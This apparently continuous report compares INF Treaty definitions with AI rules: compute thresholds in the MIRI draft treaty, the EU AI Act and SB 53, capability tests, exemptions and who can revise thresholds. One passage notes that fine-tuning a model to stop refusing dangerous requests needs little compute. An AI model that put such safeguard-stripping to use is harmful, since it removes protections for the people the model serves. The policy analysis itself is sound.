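A limit on weapon platforms that use AI would bring the difficulty back. Suppose a treaty allowed armed drones but banned those that choose their own targets, and an inspector found 200 identical drones in a hangar. Hickey concedes that it would be hard to confirm which model a weapon runs, since its owner can easily change the software. A software update might take minutes, compared with perhaps half a day for a crew to swap a warhead. The INF negotiators' solution would be to ban the drone whatever software it ran, which few armies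 would now accept.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recall in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the banned SS-20 and the legal SS-25 looked identical from the outside, so inspectors needed a radiation detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors could therefore distinguish the missiles partly because engineers built a way to do so after the negotiators had agreed on a ban. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence about what a model might do that experts would generally accept.

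Other papers are more cautious about the comparison. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Finnish research institute FIIA, draws lessons from nuclear arms control but lists the INF Treaty among the agreements that collapsed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that a bilateral AI agreement could borrow from the START treaties on strategic weapons instead. The START treaties may be the better model for most AI rules, because they limited weapons that both sides kept, whereas the INF Treaty abolished a class of weapons.

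Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic." Arms control scholars know a good deal about what inspectors can see and what they reveal by looking, and Daley thinks this knowledge also applies to AI. The bargain behind some nuclear agreements may not apply, because it rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. A government that believes a lead in AI could become permanent has much less reason to accept a limit.

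None of these works compares the wording of the INF definitions with that of a proposed AI ban. The parallels below between particular treaty rules and AI rules are this report's, not those of the rules' drafters.

### Counting operations

The most detailed draft of a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China, and defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

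No inspector could test for that, so the draft bases its restrictions on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report the run in advance and get inspectors' approval. Below 10²², training is unrestricted. A separate, lower limit covers further training of existing models.

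Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They call computational resources "an available proxy." The INF negotiators also used a proxy when they set limits in kilometers for weapons they feared for their speed and accuracy. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits and describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

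The draft also requires the parties to presume that a developer that breaks the limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence. The INF Treaty's type rule had a similar effect, because once one missile had been tested with a dummy warhead, its owner could no longer argue that others of the same type were harmless. Scher and colleagues do not cite that rule. They mention the INF Treaty as a precedent for monitoring and describe it in a footnote as a ban on "most nuclear delivery systems" in its range band. That description overlooks the conventional missiles that the treaty banned and the ships and aircraft that it did not cover.

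### A worked example

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. It does about two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

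Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of one that Meta released in 2024:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The MIRI draft would ban this training run. The European Union's AI Act would not apply its stricter rules to the model, because they start at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, such as assessing the risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer may still sell the model, and may try to show that it does not pose such a risk. The INF Treaty's rule for counting missile canisters similarly put the burden of proof on the owner.

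*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects the thresholds in laws and treaty proposals. The treaty proposals range from 10²¹ FLOP, from Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, from the campaign group PauseAI, with figures from Bilge and from Trager and colleagues in between. The table shows where the example falls.

| Threshold | Law or proposal | The example's training compute |
|---|---|---|
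| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti and Wasil | 6,300 times the threshold |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bilge | 63 times |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Trager and colleagues; the MIRI draft's ban | 6.3 times |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | PauseAI; the EU AI Act | 63 percent of it |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked; California's vetoed bill SB 1047 | 6.3 percent |

These thresholds need not agree, because they serve different purposes. Biden's order only required developers to report, and a government could reasonably set a ban lower than a reporting rule if it thinks one mistake would be fatal. Still, the treaty proposals differ from one another by a factor of 10,000. Nobody knows what a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will be able to do in three years, whereas the INF negotiators, who set their limits using maps and bargaining, knew which cities a 500-kilometer missile could reach.

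A developer can also adjust a training run to stay under a compute limit. If it trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would use about 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit in MIRI's ban. The model would be worse, though perhaps not by much for some tasks. Training it on 24 trillion tokens would exceed the European threshold.

### What counts as an operation

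The rules for counting computation matter as much as the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With the smaller figure and the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. With the larger figure, it gives about 6 × 10²⁵, which is over the European threshold as well. The smaller figure is right because the other parameters aren't used in processing that token, but a lawyer who saw the formula and the model's advertised size could easily use the larger one. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, PauseAI includes the number of parameters in its threshold. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, such a rule could give quite a different result from counting operations alone.

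Chips can work faster if they store each number less precisely, and a developer might claim that each of these rougher operations should count as half of a normal one. The MIRI draft therefore counts either the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. It also defines a training run broadly enough to include later fine-tuning and large searches for good settings. The INF Treaty had no rule this careful for a cruise missile's "standard design mode".

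Training compute is more practical to regulate than most other properties of a model because an outsider can calculate an upper limit on it from the hardware. Scher and colleagues do this for 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, which would cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed for reduced-precision calculations, the chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 such chips without monitoring. By the same arithmetic, 1,600 chips could reach the ban line of 10²⁴ FLOP in 7.3 days and train the 70-billion-parameter model in about 46.

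The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann did something similar when he estimated the 9M729's range from how much fuel it could hold. Both methods show what the hardware could do, not how its owner used it. An owner might fill a missile's tank only halfway, or use a data center with 1,600 chips all year to answer customers' questions. To tell training from ordinary use, inspectors would need access to the chips or to trustworthy records of how they were used.

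### Better algorithms and longer thinking

A missile with a 500-kilometer range could reach the same places in 2019 as in 1987, although the INF limits became outdated in other ways, as cheap drones came to fly as far as cruise missiles. By contrast, a fixed compute limit would allow increasingly capable AI systems over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations.

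According to research cited by Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer who needs 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today could train an equally capable model next year with 2.1 × 10²⁴, and the year after with 0.7 × 10²⁴. Training such a model would become legal under the MIRI draft after about 20 months, though the model would be no safer. If the yearly factor were only two, this would take about 32 months.

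Progress also comes in jumps that the average doesn't show. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at once. Another jump of that size would suddenly put the 70-billion-parameter model under the ban line, and inspectors who only counted chips would see nothing unusual.

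Scher and colleagues therefore propose to restrict research on better training methods too. This is the biggest difference between their draft and the INF Treaty, which banned production and flight-testing but not design work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but say it is necessary here. If their figures are roughly right, a fixed compute limit without a research ban would only delay the banned systems by a few years. But a research ban is far harder to check than a compute limit, because an improved algorithm can be short enough to write on a whiteboard.

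Computation at the time of use also weakens the proxy. Since 2024, developers have sold models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token reply, it uses a hundred times as much computation and may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute is still 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

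An owner with enough chips could also run thousands of copies at once. A rule that measures only training would treat those copies the same as one copy on a student's rented server. The MIRI paper lists longer thinking as an early sign that large training runs may matter less. It favors stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them, because controlling how people run existing models would require more invasive measures.

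A pure compute limit would also ban a model trained on weather data with 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the model might predict storms well and be useless to anyone planning an attack.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold avoids these errors, in principle, because it is based on the danger itself. A ban on any model that can copy itself to other computers and survive there would apply however many operations went into training the model. Hickey gives self-replication as an example of a line governments might agree on.

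AI companies already use thresholds of this kind. Hickey cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which describe levels of dangerous ability and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that older versions of Anthropic's policy matched each capability level with the safety and security measures it would require, and included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 brought the largest changes so far. A company can revise its own policy whenever it likes, which is reasonable for a young technology but would be intolerable in a treaty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers only catastrophic risks, and the company says it did not design the policy to meet every legal requirement.

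A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but it learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. This is the main weakness of a capability threshold, because by then the banned model exists as a file that an employee could copy. Under the INF Treaty, a government also learned a missile's true range late, but nobody could copy a missile as quickly as a file. A capability threshold on its own is therefore better suited to deciding whether a company may release a model than to preventing anyone from building it.

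Capability tests also have problems. Hickey notes that evaluators run them differently, that the questions may have been in a model's training data, and that a fixed list of scenarios will miss dangers nobody thought of. He recommends adding red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do harm in ways the standard tests do not cover.

The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a treaty bans any model that can complete more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model succeeds at a typical task in 20 percent of single attempts. It looks legal. Now give it ten independent attempts at each task and a way to recognize success:

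1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The same model now completes about 89 percent of the tasks and is banned. Its owner would say one attempt is the normal way to use it, and a rival government would say an attacker can try as often as he likes. A treaty would have to settle this in advance by fixing the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools the model may use.

### Tested and expected capability

The INF Treaty measured a new ballistic missile by its longest test flight and a new cruise missile by how far it could fly before running out of fuel. An AI rule similarly has to measure a model by either what it has done in tests or what it could do.

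Counting only test results gives a developer a reason not to test very hard, just as the owner of a ballistic missile had a reason not to fly it past 500 kilometers. A rule that also counts potential is harder to evade, but the parties will argue over estimates. There is also less to base those estimates on than there was for the 9M729. Hoffmann could start from the missile's known length and diameter, but there is no accepted way to calculate from a model's size whether it could design a pathogen.

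Anthropic gave an example of the difference in November 2026, in two documents that *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies when AI's help with research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." In an amended prospectus for selling shares to the public, filed on November 10, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

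Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card describes a single model and the prospectus describes where the company's research is heading. But a rule for governments would have to specify which one counts. Under a rule like the one for ballistic missiles, the system card would count, and nothing would have happened yet. The rule for cruise missiles would not quite fit the prospectus, because it measured the unused potential of an existing missile, and Anthropic was also describing models that did not exist yet. The closest missile equivalent would be a government announcing that, at its engineers' current rate of progress, it will soon have a 600-kilometer missile.

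It makes sense for a company's own policy to act on an expectation, because safeguards take time to build and a company that waits for proof may not have them when the danger arrives. Between hostile governments, the same standard would lead to disputes. One could accuse the other of being about to cross the line based on a forecast, and the accused could not disprove it by opening a data center to inspectors. An expectation is a decent reason to require a developer to report or prepare, but a poor basis for declaring a violation.

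### Intended use

Rules based on use would leave most civilian AI unrestricted. For example, a treaty might ban AI systems built to choose human targets without limiting which systems hospitals and airlines can use.

Fujimoto and Benz define a military AI system roughly as one that a country's armed forces develop, operate or use. This works for a paper, but it would be a strange legal definition. If an army used a commercial chatbot to write its parking regulations, the chatbot would become a military AI system. A private firm could also build a targeting system that stayed outside the definition until the armed forces started using it.

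Hickey sees one area, drones, where a model's use may be evident from the model itself. A drone in flight needs a model that can navigate, respond without delay and run on a small onboard computer, whereas an office assistant can use a far larger model in a distant data center. An expert who examined both could probably tell which was which. Hickey expects military and civilian models for scientific, engineering and military research to be similar, and leaves open whether models for military planning will differ from civilian ones.

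He also suggests thinking about the rate at which civilian progress converts into military ability. If civilian models improve by 10 percent and military ability rises by 9 percent as a result, the rate is 0.9, and a rival has good reason to fear even civilian progress. In 2024 he thought the rate was low, because armies had barely begun to use foundation models. That estimate soon became outdated, and in 2026 Fujimoto and Benz described several partnerships in which defense contractors and leading AI companies were developing military applications.

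The MIRI draft uses intended purpose only for exceptions, under which its technical body could authorize larger training runs for activities such as self-driving cars and medicine. The INF Treaty's exception for naval missiles tested on land also depended on the owner's intentions, and the 9M729 showed how hard those were to check. Intentions would be an even weaker legal test for software than for missiles, since an owner can change a model's purpose by giving it different instructions.

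The table sets each criterion beside the INF rule that it most resembles.

| What the rule measures | Closest INF rule | When others could check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Cruise missile range, from fuel and fuel use | Before and during training | Capable models that needed little computation |
| Tested capability | Ballistic missile range, from the longest flight | After training | Abilities that the tests did not bring out |
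| Expected capability | None, since design work was free | Hardly ever | Sudden advances that nobody forecast |
| Intended use | The exception for naval missiles tested on land | After the owner has put the system to use, if at all | Owners who lie or change their minds |

Training compute is the only one of the four measures that other governments could check in time to enforce a ban on building a system, but its connection to the danger also weakens fastest.

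### The objection that AI is not a weapon

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the whole search for a line is misguided. To treat AI as a class of weapons, they write, is a "category error." Arms control counts weapons and caps their number, while AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft fraudulent emails at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, and an inspector would find the same inventory each time. What countries really compete over, in their view, is chips, factories, electricity and skilled people. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the section that contains this argument, from ideas that came out of a conversation between it and one of them.)

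This argument is hard to answer when applied to rules based on use, and Hickey's own examples support it. It is less convincing against a ban on a narrower class. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) distinguish treaties that try to block access to the technology behind a weapon from those that ban the weapon but leave the technology available. The INF Treaty did the second. Rocketry is a general-purpose technology too, and the superpowers kept launching satellites, interceptors and intercontinental missiles while they destroyed their SS-20s and Pershings.

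But the comparison with rocketry only goes so far. An SS-20 was a separate object with one job, and a country could scrap it without losing any weather satellites, but a large AI model is itself the general-purpose product. By MIRI's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models but would stop companies from training new ones at that scale, even models meant only for writing legal briefs. Such a ban would therefore deprive whole industries of their next product, whereas the INF Treaty only took some missiles from two armies.

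Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing time, models and talent cannot be inspected or limited. Others disagree about computing. Daley points out that data centers and their power supplies are large and visible, and that an agreement could require operators to log how they use their chips. He examines a milder rule than a ban, under which the United States and China would have to declare every training run above a certain size. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation is substantial, since engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing private data, and governments would have to set up a partial inspection system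 before they needed a complete one.

Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal slightly supports the opposing view. They want the United States to deny advanced chips and related technology to China and other rivals. To do that, officials have to specify which chips count as advanced and then find them. So their policy would also fail if officials couldn't draw a measurable line around hardware.

Evidence about how export controls work in practice is more troubling for Baker and Daley. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled sellers about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. A Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organizations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services. An inspector who counted every chip in China would miss the chips used this way, because they would be in another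 country. Daley accepts that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services.

Daley adds a problem that better technology may not solve. Every check that reassures one side can also reveal something valuable about the other, such as how it trains its models. Letting inspectors see less leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement will use to demand more inspections. He compares this to the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific measurement. The two governments agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, which they could not verify without on-site inspections.

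## How AI rules handle modified models, exemptions and outdated thresholds

In most of the INF disputes, the two governments argued over whether two pieces of equipment were the same type, how much an exception covered, or what to do about wording that new technology had made outdated, rather than over the 500-kilometer limit itself. AI rules face the same problems, whatever they measure. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53, a law on the largest models, took effect in January 2026. Both regulate models rather than ban them, but they still have to define which models they cover, as does the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

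### When a changed model is still the same model

A developer can change an AI model in an afternoon, whereas an army needed years and a factory to change a missile. The developer can fine-tune the model (train it a little more on new examples), distill it (train a smaller model to imitate its answers), or merge it with another model by averaging their parameters. After a few such steps, lawyers could argue either way about whether the result is still the original model.

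The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the AI Act's rules on these models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and therefore read the word "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and whatever the developer does to it later "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models."

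Operations from successive rounds of training therefore add up. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, sells it, and later trains it further with another 3 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the law now presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. Similarly, a new ballistic missile could come under the INF ban when its owner flew it farther than before.

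The INF Treaty never tied "type" to anything as definite as a training run. Nobody could say whether the Oreshnik was the same type as the RS-26, but a company's records will usually show which training run a model came from. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But the guidelines carry more weight than the State Department's 1988 letter on long test flights did, because the Commission enforces the rules it is interpreting.

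According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says the test never applies to the original developer.

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, one-third is 10²⁵. A company could therefore use 9 × 10²⁴ operations to modify it and stay below the one-third threshold, even though that is nearly the amount at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk. If three companies did this in turn, they would add 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, almost doubling the compute used in the original training, and none of them would pass one-third. However, the Commission promises to judge each case on its facts, which might catch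 companies working together.

If a modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used, it should compare the compute it used itself with one-third of the legal threshold, according to the law firm Freshfields. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In the example above, a company that knows how much the original developer used may use three times as much compute as one that does not.

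The one-third test measures how much compute went into a change, which is a poor guide to its effect. Getting a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take only a tiny fraction of the original compute. Merging models takes even less. Averaging two 70-billion-parameter models requires one addition and one division per pair of parameters, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, far less than a trillionth of what it took to train either. The INF type rule avoided this problem because it depended on an event, such as one test with a dummy warhead, rather than on the amount of work done.

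SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its count includes the original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and "other material modifications" by the developer. A model that a company trains with 9 × 10²⁵ operations before release and 2 × 10²⁵ afterward is therefore covered. But the law's duties fall on a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. If one company did the first part of the training and an unrelated company did the second, on a literal reading neither would be covered. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a covered model, but it does not define that phrase, which leaves about as much room for argument as "type" did in the INF Treaty.

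The MIRI draft is stricter about existing models. It counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, and it bans post-training runs above 10²³ operations, a tenth of its limit for new models. Scher and colleagues explain that the parameters of many large models are already public, so governments cannot stop people from using those models but could try to prevent large changes to them.

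The draft applies this limit to each run separately and has no rule for adding runs together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² operations would total nine times the limit, though inspectors would have to approve each one and could refuse if they noticed the pattern. Runs just under 10²² need no approval. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could finish one in about a week and pass 10²³ in total after eleven. A government might argue that eleven consecutive runs are really one, but the draft gives it no rule for deciding. Wording like SB 53's would close this gap.

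Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers, is harder to fix. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters. Generating the answers doesn't change the large model's parameters, so it probably doesn't count as training. A developer could pass on some of the ability of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations to a small model whose training stays below the banned level. Inspectors could still stop this if the small model's training exceeded 10²² operations, since they would see the training data and could withhold approval.

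### What the rules let through

The INF Treaty's exception for booster rockets had limits that an outsider could check by counting, such as the cap of 35 fixed launchers per side. Few exemptions in AI rules have such limits.

| What the rule lets through | Source | A limit that can be counted | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster rockets | INF Treaty | 35 launchers per side | Sites and launches, by satellite |
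| Research before sale | EU AI Act | None | Whether the model is on the market |
| Narrow models | EU guidelines | 10²³ operations, but only as a guide | What the model produces and how broad its skills are |
| Safety evaluations, medicine, self-driving vehicles | MIRI draft | None in the text | Each run, under the treaty body's oversight |
| Military and intelligence data centers | MIRI draft | None | Less than at other data centers |
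| Small groups of chips | MIRI draft | 16 H100-equivalents | Purchases and large sites, but hardly a scattered network |

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market." The exemption has no limit on the size or number of models, or on how long it lasts. It ends when a model is sold or released, which is easy to observe, but a company that keeps a model for its own researchers may never do either. The Commission expects companies to estimate their compute before a large run starts, and to notify it in advance if they expect to cross the threshold. But a company that says it has no plan to sell its model can argue that it owes no notice, and the Commission would then have to judge its intentions.

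The MIRI draft exempts from its research ban work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities." It restricts new training methods that would "significantly" raise the abilities of general systems or "dramatically" cut the compute they need. Neither adverb sets a measurable threshold. Suppose a team working on a climate model finds a method that trains any model with 30 percent less compute. Its permitted research may have become restricted, and an official would have to decide whether 30 percent is dramatic. The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is simpler and harsher, because it restricts any improvement in the efficiency of AI development.

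**Safety testing.** Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body could authorize runs above the ban line for safety evaluations and for other activities that its director considers safe. The draft doesn't limit the number or size of these runs. As a safeguard, the United States and China could each veto an authorization. In the website's version, two-thirds of a council of 15 governments must agree. The ten elected members could therefore approve an exemption over the objections of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept this rule.

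Under the EU guidelines, a developer may not use added safeguards to argue that its model falls outside the systemic-risk class. Similarly, a missile banned by the INF Treaty stayed banned after its owner removed the warhead. The reason is much the same, since a developer can remove the safeguards and a missile's owner can put the warhead back.

**Narrow scientific models.** The EU guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A weather model trained with 10²⁴ operations is outside the class because it generates none of these. A speech transcription model trained above the threshold meets both criteria because it produces text, but the guidelines exclude it because it can do only one task. They also include a model below 10²³ operations if it has unusually broad abilities.

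An outsider can easily check whether a model writes text, but whether its abilities are broad enough is a matter of judgment, and the results of these two tests may not match how dangerous the model is. A model that designs proteins but cannot write a sentence would seem to fall outside the class, even if its designs could help someone make a toxin. That is acceptable in a law about general-purpose models, because other laws are left to cover such dangers. A treaty that copied the exemption would need to take account of a narrow model's purpose.

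**Military and national security use.** Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The Act does not limit these systems or require a list of them. The MIRI draft could not work with such an exclusion, so it covers military computers. It allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties may find this unfair. Their draft does not cap the number of sites a government may call sensitive.

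The booster exception suggests adding a cap. It allowed 35 fixed launchers at known sites, which were plenty for research and of little use in a war, but no similar number seems to exist for AI chips. Suppose each government could keep 10,000 H100-equivalent chips at listed sites that no foreigner may enter. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would reach the ban line of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. To make such a run take a full year, the cap would have to be about 32 chips, which would be useless to an intelligence agency.

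**Training split across sites.** A developer could also spread its chips over many buildings so that no single site looks important. To counter this, the MIRI draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner networks them to work together. It also forbids moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring and restricts research on training over long distances.

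The figure of 25 gigabits has a practical basis, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates. A full set of updates for a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 1,120 gigabits, which takes 45 seconds to send at 25 gigabits per second and about 19 minutes over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second. Slow links make ordinary training impractical, though better methods could change that.

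Suppose someone puts 15 chips in each of 100 buildings and links them over the internet. Under the draft, this is one illegal cluster of 1,500 chips, but an inspector who visited any one building would find only 15, which is legal. Daley calls this a problem of accounting and attribution rather than detection, and asks how a treaty should add up a run that several companies or countries share. The draft answers the legal side of his question fairly well. In practice, someone would still have to discover that the 100 buildings were linked, probably from sales records or an employee's tip.

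### Who can move the line

The INF Treaty's limits were very hard to change because amendments had to be ratified, as the treaty itself had been. The treaty, whose text is in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), set up the Special Verification Commission to resolve questions about compliance and agree on measures "to improve the viability and effectiveness of this Treaty." According to the State Department report that the White House sent to the Senate, the commission could adjust technical details in the inspection and elimination protocols without an amendment, provided that the changes did not affect the parties' "basic obligations."

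So the commission could have approved a new way to crush a missile, but it could not have lowered the 500-kilometer floor to 400, which would have required the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Even within its powers, the commission could act only when both governments agreed.

The European Union made its threshold much easier to revise. The law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, requires the Commission to amend the figure of 10²⁵ "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object.

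The Commission has been slow to use this power. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that dozens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months, and that experts and governments had asked for a new figure without getting a commitment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act on July 8, but the consolidated text of July 27 still has 10²⁵. The power to update a threshold does little good if the official body that holds it hesitates to use it, although a stable threshold does give companies some certainty.

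The Commission was faster to change a figure in its own guidelines. It proposed a different threshold for general-purpose models in a public consultation in spring 2025. By July it had changed the figure to 10²³, after deciding that some of the small research models behind its first proposal were unrepresentative.

American law leaves compute thresholds to legislators. California's SB 53 specifies a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its text. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would require developers to put models that meet it through a federal testing program before deploying them. The bill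 will lapse on January 3, 2027, if Congress has not passed it by then.

Under the MIRI draft, the director of the technical body could immediately change the compute thresholds, the limit on unmonitored chips or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council, at first just the United States and China, approved it. Either country could veto it, so a developer whose government planned to do so would only have to wait a month. In the website's version, a simple majority of the 15 governments could keep the change in force.

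A senator who voted for this treaty would be approving the threshold of 10²⁴ operations and any other number that the United States and China later agreed on. The INF Treaty did not let its commission make this kind of decision.

The European and MIRI thresholds would probably move in opposite directions. The AI Act targets models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, which the Commission says is not a fixed level of ability. As developers train larger models, the Commission has reason to raise the number so that the extra duties fall on a few leading models rather than dozens. MIRI wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, so its number has to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability drops by a factor of three each year, MIRI's ban threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years, and the permitted group of unmonitored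 chips from 16 to fewer than two. Daley warns that there will be a political fight when such a threshold becomes obsolete, in which some objections expose real defects and others are meant to kill the agreement.

### Limits instead of bans

In December 2018, when the United States was about to leave the INF Treaty, the political scientists Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz proposed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that future treaties limit weapons rather than ban them, so that the treaties would last longer. They granted that a ban is easier to verify, but argued that a permanent ban leaves governments no room to adapt. By 2018, both Russia and the United States had reasons to want at least a few intermediate-range missiles, and about 95 percent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had joined. Blair and Schwartz thought a treaty that allowed each side a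 modest number of these missiles might have survived.

They also recommended limiting future treaties to nuclear weapons, including rising powers in any treaty that covered other weapons too, and continuing inspections for as long as a treaty lasted. Limiting treaties to nuclear weapons would bring back the problem of telling nuclear warheads from conventional ones, which the INF negotiators avoided by banning conventional missiles too. The advice about inspections is hard to fault, because INF inspections ended in 2001 and Russia would have found an inspector's report on the 9M729 harder to deny than an American statement based on secret intelligence.

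A limit on numbers suits missiles better than AI models, because a country can fire each missile only once but can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. A treaty that let each government train two models a year above 10²⁴ operations would slow the competition and give rivals some warning. That might be enough if the danger comes from the competition itself, but it would do little to address MIRI's fear that a single model could be fatal.

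Blair and Schwartz's most original proposal was a "Changing Circumstances Clause." Any party could invoke it to start a fixed period of renegotiation, and the treaty would lapse if the parties failed to agree. They expected this to put more pressure on both sides than the Special Verification Commission had. The clause would also have helped a government that wanted to end the treaty, since it could invoke the clause and then refuse every offer. The INF Treaty already let a party leave with six months' notice, but that party had to take the blame for leaving.

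The table compares what happens under each arrangement when the parties cannot agree on a new number.

| Rule | Who can change the number | If they do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 500 and 5,500 km | Both governments, with ratification | The old limits stay |
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | The old threshold stays |
| SB 53, 10²⁶ | California's legislature | The old threshold stays |
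| MIRI draft, 10²⁴ | The director for thirty days, then the United States and China together | The old threshold returns |
| Blair and Schwartz's clause | The parties, in renegotiation | The treaty lapses |

A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models every year, so a government that wanted a looser AI treaty could get one by vetoing every change and waiting.
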